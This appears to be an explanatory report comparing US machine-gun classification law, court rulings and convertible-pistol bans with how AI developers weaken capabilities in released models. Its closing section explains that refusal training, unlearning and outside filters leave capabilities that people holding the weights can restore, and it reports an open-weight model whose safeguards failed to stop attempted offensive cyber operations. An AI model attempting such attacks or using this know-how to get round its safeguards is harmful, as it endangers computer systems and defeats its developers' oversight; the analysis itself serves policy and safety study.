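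## How was it checked that a civilian gun was not a machine gun?

ATF decides whether a particular rifle is a machine gun, but usually only if someone asks. Its Firearms and Ammunition Technology Division in Martinsburg, West Virginia, examines guns for manufacturers, importers, police and prosecutors. The division also provides expert witnesses for trials, according to ATF's *Firearms and Ammunition Technology*. A manufacturer who asks for an opinion therefore gets it from the office whose staff might testify in a later court case about the gun.

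### From sample to letter

*Manufacturing NFA Firearms*, a chapter of ATF's handbook on the Act, says that no law or regulation requires American manufacturers to have a gun classified before they produce it, though it calls sending in a prototype "a good business practice". Importers have less choice, because they need the government's approval to bring a gun into the country.

Companies ask the ATF to check their guns mainly because of the penalties for a mistake. Breaking the National Firearms Act can mean up to ten years in prison, and a company that misjudges its own product may have to recall it. Gun Rights Foundation's *TGR ATF Pistol Brace Classification*, a copy of an ATF notice, gives these risks as reasons why many licensed companies submit their guns voluntarily.

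The company starts by sending ATF a written request to classify the gun. The federal regulations on *Registration and Identification of Firearms* require it to describe the gun completely and accurately, under penalty of perjury, name the manufacturer or importer, and supply a sample. ATF's *How do I send in a firearm or ammunition to FATD* says that the agency does not classify guns from drawings, photographs, diagrams or written descriptions, and that applicants must ship the physical item.

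The sample must include every accessory that could affect its legal class. In December 2018, ATF's *Discontinuance of Accessory Classifications* ended the separate classification of most accessories. Anyone who wants to know how an accessory affects a gun's class now has to send a gun with the accessory installed, and ATF returned the loose samples it was holding without classifying them. The change makes sense because an accessory may affect the class of some guns but not others. For an unfinished gun or a kit, the applicant must also send any equipment, instructions and marketing material that the buyer would receive.

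Examiners then study the gun's configuration and physical features and test-fire it. In at least one disputed case, ATF also timed how long it took to make an identical gun fire automatically.

ATF sends its decision to the applicant in a letter, which the applicant can generally rely on as ATF's official position. But ATF reserves the right to change the classification if it later finds a mistake or the law changes. Except for decisions about which component is the frame or receiver, the letter applies only to the sample, design and configuration that the applicant submitted. A manufacturer who changes the gun after receiving a letter therefore has no ATF opinion on the new version.

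ATF may keep the sample if returning it would cause someone to break the law, for example because the gun turned out to be an unregistered machine gun.

### Guns that had never fired automatically

A gun can pass the firing test and still be a machine gun. In the early 1980s, ATF classified several semi-automatic guns as machine guns under the words "designed to shoot" in the legal definition, because a simple change would make them fire automatically.

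The first of these decisions, Ruling 82-2, concerned a 9-millimetre pistol. ATF (1982) explained that the "readily restored" test covered guns that had once fired automatically but no longer did. The "designed" test covered guns that had never fired automatically but had features that "facilitate full automatic fire by simple modification". Without the "designed" test, a company could sell a new gun that was easy to convert to automatic fire and argue that there was nothing to restore.

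In Ruling 82-8, ATF (1982) reached the same conclusion about two more pistols and a carbine (a short, light rifle). In Ruling 83-5, ATF (1983) classed a semi-automatic copy of the Sten, a British submachine gun of the Second World War, as a machine gun. The copy had the same design characteristics as the original except for a change that limited it to one shot per trigger pull, and ATF judged that this change did not make it different enough.

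None of the three rulings defines "simple" by a number of minutes or a level of skill. ATF compared the guns with others on the market and found that their combination of features was not typical of sporting firearms. This comparison gives a designer some guidance, but it depends on what other companies sell.

ATF did not apply Ruling 82-2 to pistols made before January 19, 1982, or Ruling 82-8 to guns made before June 21 of that year. Two pistols made a few days apart could therefore be equally easy to convert but belong to different legal classes. The exemption spared owners who had bought a lawful product, but it left the earlier guns in circulation without the controls that ATF now thought their design required.

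### How many hours count as "readily"?

Courts have had to decide how much work the phrase "readily restored" allows for guns that once fired automatically. The main decisions come from federal appeals courts called circuits, which each cover a region and do not bind one another.

In one of the cases, Mark Brown tried to sell a rifle to a gun shop in Tucson, Arizona. A dealer, MK Specialties, had rebuilt it from decommissioned M-14s, military rifles that the government classes as machine guns. The rebuilt rifle did not fire automatically. The shop's manager asked ATF how it was classified. ATF had already decided that other rifles of this model were machine guns, so an agent seized Brown's in May 2001.

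The government then brought a civil forfeiture action, a lawsuit against the property itself, so the Ninth Circuit's decision is named *United States of America v. TRW Rifle 7.62X51MM Caliber* (2006). ATF reported that it took 45 minutes to make an identical rifle fire automatically. Brown's expert, who owned MK Specialties, thought the report had missed a step and estimated the total at about two hours. The court accepted his figure but still ruled for the government.

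The judges used a dictionary in print in 1968, when Congress added the phrase to the law, which defined "readily" partly by speed and partly by ease. The court conceded that two hours was "not an insignificant amount of time", but considered it reasonably fast and thought a skilled worker could do the job without much difficulty. Brown also offered an estimate that returning the rifle to its original military specifications would take about five hours. The court rejected this as irrelevant because a restored gun only has to fire automatically, not match the original.

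The Sixth Circuit had recently reached the same result for the same model of rifle, based on an estimate of six hours. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the Eighth Circuit had accepted a longer time, about an eight-hour working day in a properly equipped machine shop.

None of these courts said how long it must take to make a gun fire automatically for the gun to fall outside the definition of a machine gun. A manufacturer can learn from the rulings only that a day's work may not be enough. The Sixth Circuit also listed ease and equipment as factors, and an owner without a machine shop or the training to use one could not do an eight-hour job that requires both.

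The estimates in Brown's case also came from specialists, namely ATF's technical branch and the man whose company had rebuilt the rifle. Most owners would presumably take longer. A similar test for AI models would need to specify whose hours count and what computers they may use, because an expert team can restore a weakened model with far less effort than a lone beginner.

### Can a machine gun ever leave the class?

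Brown also argued that his rifle's "original state" was the condition in which MK Specialties had sold it, so making it fire automatically would be a modification, not a restoration. The Ninth Circuit said he was trying to "split semantic hairs". The rifle came from machine guns, and the judges thought it would be absurd if someone could escape the law by taking a machine gun apart and rebuilding it as something that could easily be made automatic again.

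ATF had long taken a stricter view, known as "once a machine gun, always a machine gun". Under this policy, the receiver of a machine gun legally remained a machine gun, no matter how its owner altered it, until it was completely destroyed. ATF's accepted methods of destruction include melting, shredding and crushing.

A licensed manufacturer, F.J. Vollmer & Co., challenged the policy. The gun-law writers Bardwell and St. Claire described the case in *Small Arms Review* in 1997. In 1988, on advice from ATF's regional officials, Vollmer altered the receivers of 175 semi-automatic rifles to match those of a machine gun. It planned to sell the rifles with registered conversion devices, which private buyers could lawfully own. ATF's headquarters overruled the regional office and decided that each altered rifle was itself a new machine gun, which the 1986 ban barred private buyers from owning.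 Headquarters added that the rifles would remain machine guns even if Vollmer restored them exactly.

In 1994 the appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed with ATF about the altered rifles. The regional officials' advice had contradicted the statute, so it did not bind the agency. But the court disagreed about a rifle that Vollmer had changed back. ATF could not explain why this rifle was easier to convert than an identical one that nobody had altered, and the court called ATF's policy "incredible".

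Vollmer then asked the government to pay its legal fees, which required showing that ATF's position lacked substantial justification. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed that decision in 1996, finding "no reasonable basis" for the policy. It reduced the award by 30 percent because Vollmer had lost part of the case. The ruling is binding only in the District of Columbia, but anyone with a grievance against a federal agency can sue there.

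Bardwell and St. Claire expected the same reasoning to help owners of former military M-14s, because the court had compared the finished receiver with an approved semi-automatic one and had not relied on the gun's origin. The later M-14 decisions went against the owners, but they can be reconciled with the earlier case. Vollmer's rifles had left the factory as semi-automatics and been returned to that condition, while Brown's came from guns built to fire automatically. The Ninth Circuit also relied on how easily Brown's rifle could be made to fire automatically again, and did not hold that every former machine gun must always be classified as one.

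But there is still disagreement about whether a gun's history matters. The reasoning in *Vollmer* suggests treating two physically identical guns alike, since they are equally easy to convert. Under the Act's word "restored", however, one of them may be a machine gun because it used to be one.

If a rule for AI models copied the word "restored", it would cover a model with a suppressed capability but might miss one that had never learned the capability and could easily be taught it. For safety, how easily the capability can be added matters more than whether the model once had it.

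### What an owner must know

A gun's legal class does not settle whether its owner has committed a crime. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police and ATF agents had searched Staples's home and found an AR-15 that someone had altered. In ATF's tests, the rifle fired more than one shot per trigger pull. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it, and that it hardly worked properly even as a semi-automatic.

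The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove Staples knew his gun could fire automatically, only that he knew he had a dangerous device of a kind likely to be regulated. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the owner knew of the features that made the gun a machine gun. The government had compared the offence to hand grenade and narcotics offences, where knowing that one has something dangerous can be enough. Thomas replied that Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so owning one does not by itself give a person reason to expect strict regulation. The possible ten-year sentence also made him doubt that Congress meant to punish people who did not know what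 they had.

Two justices agreed with the result in a separate opinion, and two dissented. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the dissenters that the offence could count as a public welfare offence, a category of crimes involving hazardous goods for which prosecutors need not prove the usual guilty knowledge. The majority called its holding narrow and declined to set a general rule for other crimes.

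*Staples* protects an innocent owner from prison, but the owner may still lose the gun. Brown's case concerned only the forfeiture of the rifle, and in such cases the burden of proof passes to the owner once the government shows probable cause. The government therefore has to prove much less to take a prohibited object than to punish the person who held it.

That distinction would also be useful for AI models, since many people who download a model will not know how easily its safeguards can be removed.

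### How reliable is the system?

The most obvious weakness is that a manufacturer can skip the check. ATF may then learn about a badly designed gun only after customers have bought it. ATF seized Brown's rifle because a shop manager happened to ask.

If someone does submit a gun, a favourable answer may not last. ATF wrote several letters classing bump stocks as unregulated parts before it banned them in 2018. In its 2022 rule on gun kits, *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms*, it also declined to carry over earlier decisions that certain unfinished frames and kits were not firearms. Reeves, a firearms lawyer, warned companies in *Small Arms Review* that they would have to submit those products again.

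Outsiders also have trouble checking ATF's work. Giffords' *Reform NFA Determination Process* (2020), a memo from a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, objects that ATF publishes some rulings but sends most of its opinions by letter only to the company that asked. Some recipients publish their letters, usually when the answer is favorable. Giffords found no public explanation of how ATF chooses which rulings to publish, and called for a published framework, the release of every letter and a review of old decisions.

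Giffords also accuses ATF of deferring too much to manufacturers' descriptions of how people will use their products. Its examples concern short-barreled guns. In a 2017 letter, ATF decided that a Mossberg gun with a barrel of about 14.4 inches was not a short-barreled shotgun, because it had a grip instead of a shoulder stock. ATF warned that the classification might change if someone concealed the gun on their person. In another letter, ATF accepted a brace for steadying a pistol against the forearm, provided that nobody used it as a shoulder stock.

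Giffords argues that a gun's class should depend on its design, since a manufacturer cannot control what a buyer does with it. This is a strong objection, because an examiner learns nothing about the product from a condition on its later use. Such a condition also moves responsibility from the company that designed the product to thousands of customers who may never see the letter. According to Giffords, the decision on the brace also encouraged other companies to release similar products, so an error in one letter can affect a whole market.

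ATF has a reasonable case on several of these points. The Act does not require it to give manufacturers an opinion on whether a new gun is a machine gun, so the letters are a service that helps companies avoid breaking the law by accident. Requiring a physical sample keeps the agency from being misled by flattering descriptions. According to the notice that Gun Rights Foundation copied, examiners look at a gun's physical characteristics and other objective design features, which is close to what Giffords wants.

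ATF would also struggle to do without the power to correct its letters, because a single mistaken opinion would then protect a dangerous design permanently. *Vollmer* confirms that bad advice from officials cannot override the statute. ATF has sometimes softened the effect of a correction, as it did with the cut-off dates in 1982. Its 2022 rule also preserved existing decisions about which part of a complete gun is the frame or receiver, partly to limit the cost to industry.

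The case for keeping the letters private is weaker. Publishing them would let outsiders spot inconsistent decisions and give small companies the same guidance as large ones. It would also show every manufacturer how close a design can come to a machine gun without being classified as one, but companies can already learn that from the letters that recipients choose to release.

Giffords thinks ATF is too lenient, while Vollmer showed in court that it had been too strict. Both complaints arise because the agency applies loosely worded tests to one object at a time and usually explains its reasons only to the applicant.

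### Unfinished guns and the latest dispute over "readily"

The newest cases concern whether an object is a gun at all. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, as well as their frames and receivers. By the 2010s, companies were selling kits and nearly finished frames that buyers could complete at home, without a background check or a serial number. Police have difficulty tracing these weapons, often called ghost guns.

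Another reason for ATF to revise its rules was that its old definition described a frame or receiver as one piece housing all the main firing components. In most modern guns, these components are split between pieces or work differently. Some courts had begun to apply the old wording strictly, and ATF warned that if other courts did the same, as many as 90 percent of the guns in the United States might have no frame or receiver that the law could regulate.

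The 2022 rule updated that definition, defined "readily" and brought many kits under the law. Companies that make these kits commercially must obtain licences, mark the products with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. The rule does not cover unformed blocks of metal or other raw materials.

The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Reuters' *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) explains that the justices considered only whether ATF had exceeded its authority and left the constitutional questions open. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, and Defense Distributed, which makes some of the products, took those questions back to US District Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas.

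O'Connor ruled for them on August 17, 2026. He held that the rule violates the Second Amendment by restricting access to the components people need to make or repair their own guns, and that it is too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee. His order protects Defense Distributed and, for some of the company's products, members of the foundation. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) adds that the injunction is permanent and covers people who join the foundation later. A lawyer for the gun control group Everytown called the decision "egregiously wrong" and expected the Justice Department to appeal.

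The order does not change the definition of a machine gun. In 2006, the Ninth Circuit found the meaning of "readily restored" plain and refused to give Brown the benefit of any doubt. Lawmakers could still make the test more precise by specifying a number of hours and the skill and equipment assumed. Companies would then know what standard they had to meet, though some would probably design their products to barely exceed it.

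## How did owners regain rapid fire, and how did the law respond?

Some owners of semi-automatic rifles bought accessories that let them shoot much faster. The makers said these accessories did not turn the rifle into a machine gun, and years of argument followed over the wording of the 1934 definition of a machine gun. Other owners illegally fitted conversion devices, which make a gun fire automatically. Nobody seriously disputes that the definition covers these devices, but they are small, cheap and hard to keep out of circulation.

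### Bump stocks

Some shooters use a technique called bump firing to fire semi-automatic guns very fast, and a bump stock is an accessory that makes this easier. ATF told companies more than ten times, under several administrations, that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun.

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas fired hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd from semi-automatic rifles fitted with bump stocks. He killed 58 people and wounded more than 500, by the count the Supreme Court used in *Cargill*. ATF then reversed its position, although neither the device nor the Act had changed since its earlier letters. Its 2018 rule classified bump stocks as machine guns and required owners to destroy them or hand them in, or face prosecution. ATF estimated that the public may have held as many as 520,000 of them.

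Michael Cargill, a Texas gun dealer, surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued. A trial judge sided with ATF, as did a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. All of the Fifth Circuit's judges then reheard the case, and a majority found the legal definition of a machine gun ambiguous. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in favour of the person it would punish. In June 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled for Cargill, by six votes to three, but because it found that the definition plainly excluded bump stocks.

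### The reasoning in *Cargill*

Justice Thomas's majority opinion first interpreted the definition's phrase "by a single function of the trigger" as referring to how the trigger sets off the firing mechanism. On that reading, a semi-automatic rifle needs a new function of the trigger for each shot, with or without a bump stock. The bump stock shortens the time between functions but does not combine them into one.

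ATF had argued that the shooter pulls the trigger only once to begin the sequence. The majority objected that this reasoning would also cover a rifle with no accessory, since a skilled shooter can bump fire one. ATF accepted that such a rifle does not fire multiple shots by a single function of the trigger.

Thomas also wrote that even if one function of the trigger were enough to start the firing, the rifle would not continue "automatically", because the shooter has to keep applying pressure with the other hand. ATF replied that someone firing a true machine gun also has to keep holding the trigger down. The majority answered that holding the trigger is part of the trigger's function, while pressure from the other hand is additional. It also compared the rifle to the Ithaca Model 37, an old shotgun that ATF conceded could not fire several shots automatically, although its owner could fire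 it quickly.

Finally, ATF argued that a moving trigger should not be enough to defeat the ban on machine guns, because courts presume that Congress does not write laws that are easy to evade. The majority thought this presumption applied only when a reading would make a law more or less useless. It said that excluding bump stocks came "nowhere close" to doing that, because the Act still covered every conventional machine gun.

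In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that in ordinary English a "function of the trigger" is what the shooter does to start the firing, and that a person with a bump stock pulls the trigger once, keeps up steady pressure and fires a stream of bullets. She argued that Congress had set out to restrict this in 1934. She warned that the majority's reading would let manufacturers and gun users get around the law with devices that differ from a machine gun only in their internal workings, and that people would die because of it.

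The majority explains how the trigger works better than the dissent does, and its reading gives examiners a test they can apply at a workbench, but the dissent better explains why people wanted the law. In 1934 the House committee adopted the wording after Frederick had dismissed Hill's worry about a gun of this kind. It is hard to say what the committee would have done about a bump stock, because it also wanted to leave ordinary semi-automatic guns alone, and a limit on firing speed could have covered some of them.

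Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the majority but wrote separately that the Las Vegas shooting had shown a bump stock can be as lethal as a machine gun, and that Congress could amend the Act. States can also act on their own. California already prohibits "multiburst trigger activators", which include any trigger-activating device built to increase a semi-automatic gun's rate of fire, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1127* (2025), an analysis of a later gun bill. Such a rule covers any new accessory that works through the trigger, whatever its mechanism. But a legislature has to decide how large an increase to prohibit, or it risks covering minor trigger improvements.

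Anyone writing rules for weakened AI models faces the same choice. A rule that specifies how a model could do harm is easier to test than one that specifies the harm itself, but it is also easier to get round.

### Forced-reset triggers

The next dispute concerned forced-reset triggers, replacement triggers that also let a shooter fire a semi-automatic rifle much faster. ATF treated some of them as machine guns and seized or collected many. The best-known maker, Rare Breed Triggers, argued that each shot still required a separate function of the trigger. The company had a stake in *Cargill* and joined a brief in the case.

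Federal judges disagreed about the triggers. In 2023 a judge in New York sided with the government at a preliminary stage and stopped Rare Breed from selling them. In July 2024, a few weeks after *Cargill*, Judge O'Connor in Texas held that the triggers were not machine guns.

The Justice Department, by then under President Trump, settled the litigation in May 2025. Rare Breed could sell its triggers for rifles, and ATF agreed to return those it had taken. In exchange, the company promised to enforce its patents against imitators and not to develop such triggers for pistols. The government thus gave up using the National Firearms Act to stop these sales, but kept two limits on supply through its agreement with one company.

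The settlement is weaker than a rule because a patent eventually expires and other companies never promised to keep the triggers out of pistols. More than a dozen states sued in June 2025 to stop the government from returning triggers to states that ban them. The settlement did not override those bans. It also did not change the federal definition of a machine gun, so a trigger with a different design could raise the same question again.

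### How many conversion devices have police found?

ATF has published several counts of conversion devices. *Updates to Previous Recommendations* covers conversion parts that ATF itself took into custody, while *Privately Made Firearms* covers suspected devices that police recovered in crimes and submitted to ATF for tracing. In tracing, ATF tries to follow a gun's history.

| What ATF counted | Period | Number |
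|---|---|---|
| Conversion parts taken into ATF custody | 2012–2016 | 814 |
| Conversion parts taken into ATF custody | 2017–2021 | 5,454 |
| Devices recovered in crimes and traced | 2019–2021 | 2,348 |
| Devices recovered in crimes and traced | 2022–2023 | 8,740 |

The number of conversion devices traced each year rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023, despite a drop to 148 in 2020. According to ATF, conversion devices also made up almost 55 percent of the illegal firearms recovered in its investigations between 2017 and 2021 (1,704 of 3,122).

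These numbers almost certainly reflect a real increase, but they exaggerate or understate it by an unknown amount. ATF attributes the rise both to more devices being made and to police getting better at recognising them. Since January 2022, ATF's technical staff have trained 6,802 law enforcement employees to identify conversion devices and homemade guns. In August 2024, ATF also made conversion devices easier to report in its tracing software, so later counts could rise even if criminals were using no more of them.

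The totals are still probably too low. Police do not submit every device they find, and ATF thinks that agencies hold many more homemade weapons than they have reported. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Pistols* (2026), from the office of Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont, reports that ATF recovered more than 31,000 conversion devices between 2019 and 2023, nearly three times the 11,088 that ATF traced in those years. The larger number may include devices that nobody submitted for tracing, but the governor's office did not explain it.

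The number of devices traced in each state depends heavily on local circumstances. Florida had the most, with 1,942. North Dakota, one of the least populous states, had 980, while California had 305. North Dakota probably did not have three times as many converted guns as California. The gap more likely reflects a few large seizures or a police force that reported every device.

Where police knew the age of the person caught with a device, 32 percent were under 25 and 47 percent were 35 or older. The device counts don't measure how often people fired converted guns, because an unused device in a dealer's basement counts the same as one on a pistol in the street.

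### Imports and 3D printing

Buyers were getting some of their illegal conversion devices from foreign countries and websites, according to a research team that reviewed the problem for ATF. The team recommended that ATF train customs officers to recognise the parts and work with US Customs and Border Protection to track those entering the country.

Home production is harder to intercept because nothing crosses a border. In November 2021, ATF agents and a local drug task force searched a house in Brown County, Wisconsin, and found several 3D printers in the basement, along with conversion devices for AR-15 rifles and other homemade weapons. The owner, who had a previous felony conviction, had been trading guns for methamphetamine. He pleaded guilty to two firearms offences and received 46 months in prison. In an Ohio case the following year, investigators looking into violent extremism found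 a conversion device among the homemade guns of one suspect, who received 71 months.

Both men received long sentences, but prosecution can do little to make conversion harder or more expensive. The Brady Campaign, a gun control group, told the California Senate committee that a conversion device for a pistol costs about $25 online and that an owner could convert a suitable pistol in a few minutes. Brady was arguing for a new law, so it had reason to stress how easy this is. Even if the true figures were several times higher, conversion would still take far less work than the hours of skilled labor that courts discussed in the cases on rebuilt M-14s.

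In September 2024, the Justice Department made conversion devices a priority for its agencies and prosecutors. It also set up a committee that brought in universities, a national laboratory and the 3D printing industry. Bringing in printer companies made sense because the design for a part is a data file that anyone can copy, and police cannot seize every copy.

### Crimes with registered machine guns

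Lawfully registered machine guns have a very different record. Gun-rights groups often say that their owners have committed only two or three killings with them since 1934. They most often mention a case from Dayton, Ohio, where a police officer killed an informant with his own submachine gun in 1988.

Official testimony supports the claim that crimes with registered machine guns are very rare, but it does not support an exact number. In the 1980s ATF's director, Stephen Higgins, told Congress that there were too few such crimes for the agency to regard them as a law enforcement problem. Higgins had no motive to flatter gun owners, and he spoke while the register was still open to new guns. Nobody outside the government can confirm a total of two or three, because that would require checking guns used in crimes against the register, and registration records are confidential tax information.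 Any precise figure therefore counts only the cases that people happen to know about.

Gun-rights groups take the record as evidence that automatic fire in private hands is not dangerous, but supporters of the Act can equally cite it to show that registration works. Buyers must give fingerprints, pass a background check and wait for approval, and many registered guns have sold for tens of thousands of dollars since the 1986 ban froze the supply. People who accept these checks and prices are unlikely to be planning a robbery, and they have a lot to lose if they commit a crime.

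Conversion devices provide the same capability with no screening of the buyer. In 2022, according to Brady, someone used a converted Glock pistol in a gun battle in Sacramento that killed six people and injured twelve, and officers recovered more than 110 shell casings. The contrast with screened buyers suggests that who holds an automatic gun matters a great deal. This is somewhat encouraging for AI developers who keep a fuller model for approved users, as long as those users cannot pass it on.

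### California's law on convertible pistols

For most of its history, the federal system has dealt with machine-gun conversion by punishing whoever makes or possesses the device. California's AB 1127 instead regulates the pistol. Section 27595 of the California Penal Code has barred licensed dealers from selling a "machinegun-convertible pistol" since July 1, 2026. A dealer's first violation brings a fine of up to $1,000. A second brings a fine of up to $5,000 and possible loss of the licence. A third is a misdemeanour, and the dealer must lose the licence.

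Owners may keep their pistols. Dealers may sell any stock delivered before January 1, 2026, private owners may sell to each other through a dealer, and police and the armed forces may keep buying the pistols. The law therefore barely affects pistols already in circulation. Its effect depends on new pistols becoming harder to convert and will take years to show.

A pistol belongs to the class only if it has a particular internal feature and someone can readily convert it. This definition goes further than the federal tests "designed to shoot" and "readily restored", under which ATF has not treated ordinary Glock pistols as machine guns. The California Penal Code also expressly excludes several other designs, which gives manufacturers a clear way to comply. But if criminals found an easy way to convert one of these designs, the state would have to amend the law.

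The bill's author called convertibility a "deadly design flaw" that most handguns do not have, and blamed a small number of companies for refusing to fix it. Existing law already banned the devices and the converted guns, but supporters thought the ban had plainly failed. A manufacturer can change all its future pistols at once, while police have to find devices one by one. As of June 2025, the bill would also have made preventing the use of conversion devices one of the "reasonable controls" that state law requires of gun companies, so a company that did nothing could face civil lawsuits.

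Gun Owners of California, the only group listed in opposition, called the bill a veiled ban on Glocks, which many police officers and ordinary citizens carry because they are reliable. It argued that nearly any semi-automatic pistol could in theory count as convertible, and that criminals would ignore the law. The argument about criminals is weaker than it looks, because the law relies on compliance by manufacturers and licensed dealers, who usually obey it. The concern about lawful buyers is more serious. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety noted that all 54 Glock models then approved for sale in the state would become unavailable, and asked whether this was a sufficiently tailored response to misuse by criminals. It also warned that people might stock up before the law took effect.

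### The redesign

Gun Owners of California also complained that Glock already made newer models designed not to accept the devices, but that California kept them off the market. Dealers in the state can sell a handgun only if it is on an approved list, and a pistol must have certain safety features to be added. The safety requirements were therefore keeping out pistols that might have been harder to convert.

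Legislators dealt with part of this in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes a late change that, under certain conditions, lets a manufacturer submit a pistol already on the list for new testing without adding two of those features. This appears to let a company replace a convertible pistol with an altered version of the same model.

The governor signed the bill in October 2025. Later that month Glock announced it would discontinue many of its models, and it then released a redesigned line called the V series. The company said it was simplifying its range, but many people saw the change as a response to California's law and to lawsuits over conversion because of the timing.

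A redesign helps only if it makes rapid fire meaningfully harder to restore. California's legislators wrote into the definition that one minor alteration to the frame does not take a pistol out of the class. They did not set a minimum time or skill level that conversion must require, so someone still has to examine each new design and decide whether it has become hard enough to convert. People who sell illegal devices can also redesign their products.

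### The challenges in court

The Justice Department (2026) sued California on the day the ban took effect. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the state could not ban "the most popular type of handgun in America". The suit also challenges the state's list of approved handguns. Federal prosecutors continue to charge people who possess conversion devices, while the department opposes a state's attempt to make pistols harder to convert. These positions are consistent if the person who converts a gun bears all the responsibility, which is roughly what opponents of the law believe.

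The Justice Department asked for an immediate order to halt California's Glock ban, and US District Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused. Edwards (2026) reported for a gun-rights site, in *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, that she accepted that the Second Amendment claim might have merit. But she doubted that the department could challenge a state's gun law under the statute it was using, which lets it sue over patterns of unlawful conduct by law enforcement. She also saw no irreparable harm, since Californians could still own the pistols and buy them in several ways. By the end of July the department had filed for a longer-lasting injunction, according to Knighton (2026) in *DOJ Files for Injunction Against California's Glock Ban*.

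Connecticut's Public Act 26-41, which Governor Ned Lamont proposed and signed, bans the sale and import of convertible pistols. A violation is a felony with up to five years in prison. The law was due to take effect on October 1, 2026, but Glock and the gun industry's trade association, the NSSF, sued, and US District Judge Kari Dooley blocked it the day before. CT Mirror's *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'* (2026) reported the decision, which is a preliminary injunction and not a final ruling.

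Dooley applied the test from a 2022 Supreme Court case, *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. If the Second Amendment's text covers what a law restricts, the government has to show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. According to *Federal Judge Halts State's Ban on Glock Sales* (Edwards, 2026), Connecticut relied on "proving laws", under which officials tested guns for safety before sale, and on the restriction of machine guns. The state argued that these two traditions together justified a law against pistols that people could easily turn into machine guns.

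Dooley saw some merit in the argument but found it insufficient. Proving laws protected buyers from guns that were defective when sold, and nobody claimed that a new Glock was defective. The danger arises later, when someone commits a crime with it. The plaintiffs added that the machine gun laws already ban the conversion devices.

Dooley also objected to the law's cut-off date, in a passage quoted in Hutchison (2026), *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*. Connecticut allowed the sale of a pistol made on September 30 but not of an identical one made a day later, and she wrote that the state had offered "no adequate explanation" for the difference. Governments usually exempt existing products to be fair to people who already own or stock them, as ATF did in 1982 and Congress did in 1986. Dooley treated the exemption as a sign that the state did not consider the pistols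 very dangerous. If other judges agree, states may find it harder to defend a safety requirement that they phase in than one that they impose on everybody at once.

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said the state would continue to defend the law. A court has left a similar Maryland law in effect, according to CBS Baltimore's *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*.

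Since *Bruen*, some judges have ruled against even the older ban on machine guns. According to the California committee, by mid-2025 at least two federal trial judges had held that the 1986 ban was unconstitutional as applied to the defendants, one of whom was accused of possessing a conversion device. Other judges had upheld it.

The Supreme Court may soon settle part of the disagreement. In early December 2026, it heard arguments over a separate Connecticut law that bans AR-15s and similar rifles, and its conservative justices appeared sceptical of the ban (Hagen, 2026, *Supreme Court questions constitutionality of CT's AR-15 ban*). If the Court holds that a state cannot ban a semi-automatic rifle that millions of people lawfully own, states will have difficulty defending a ban on new sales of an equally popular pistol when the reason for the ban is what a criminal might later attach to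 it.

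## What do AI developers take out of the models they release?

A pistol maker can make conversion to automatic fire harder by redesigning one part of the gun, but an AI developer can't isolate a dangerous capability so easily, because a model's ability to attack computer systems is spread through the same weights that let it write ordinary software. Developers can keep a model from learning a dangerous capability, suppress the capability after training, block it with software outside the model, confine it to a separate module that they withhold, or release a model that is weaker at everything. These methods leave very different amounts of the capability in the released model.

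### Five ways to reduce a model

Developers filter training data to keep the model from learning the capability at all. Before training, they check the collected text with a keyword list or a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories, and remove whatever looks dangerous. Developers also train leading models by rewarding them for solving simulated tasks, so they have to remove the hacking exercises too. A strict filter also removes harmless material on related subjects, such as how to defend a network, while a loose one may leave enough for the model to work out the rest.

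Data filtering limits every user, because the developer cannot switch the missing knowledge back on for a hospital or a security firm. A model trained on filtered data is the closest AI equivalent of a rifle built without automatic fire, although someone with the weights may still be able to teach it what it missed.

Suppression starts with a model that has already learned the capability. In refusal training, the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals and fine-tunes the model until refusing becomes its most likely response. In unlearning, the developer targets the knowledge itself, fine-tuning the model on dangerous and ordinary material together so that it gets worse at the dangerous material without getting worse at the rest.

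Both methods can leave much of the capability in the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes testing a "helpful-only" version of the model that lacks the usual training against harmful requests. Anthropic used this version for several biological tests in which refusals could have hidden the model's capabilities. A suppressed model therefore resembles a machine gun altered to fire one shot at a time, which is the kind of gun the "readily restored" test covers.

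Models trained to refuse harmful requests can still answer nearly all harmless ones. Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic's app adds, Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of them and Mythos 5 refused 0.03 percent. But safeguards can fail. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports on tests by UK and US government agencies of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to carry out offensive cyber operations.

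An outside filter leaves the model unchanged. Separate software examines the request, the answer or the activity inside the model, and intervenes when it detects a forbidden subject. The developer can relax the filter for approved users and tighten it for everyone else at any time. Ordinary users face false alarms and lose some privacy, since the filter has to examine what they write.

A model with a filter is like a selective-fire gun with a lock on the switch. The lock helps while the gun stays on the maker's premises and visitors use it under supervision, but a person who takes the gun home can work on the lock undisturbed. Similarly, a filter gives little protection once the model's weights are public.

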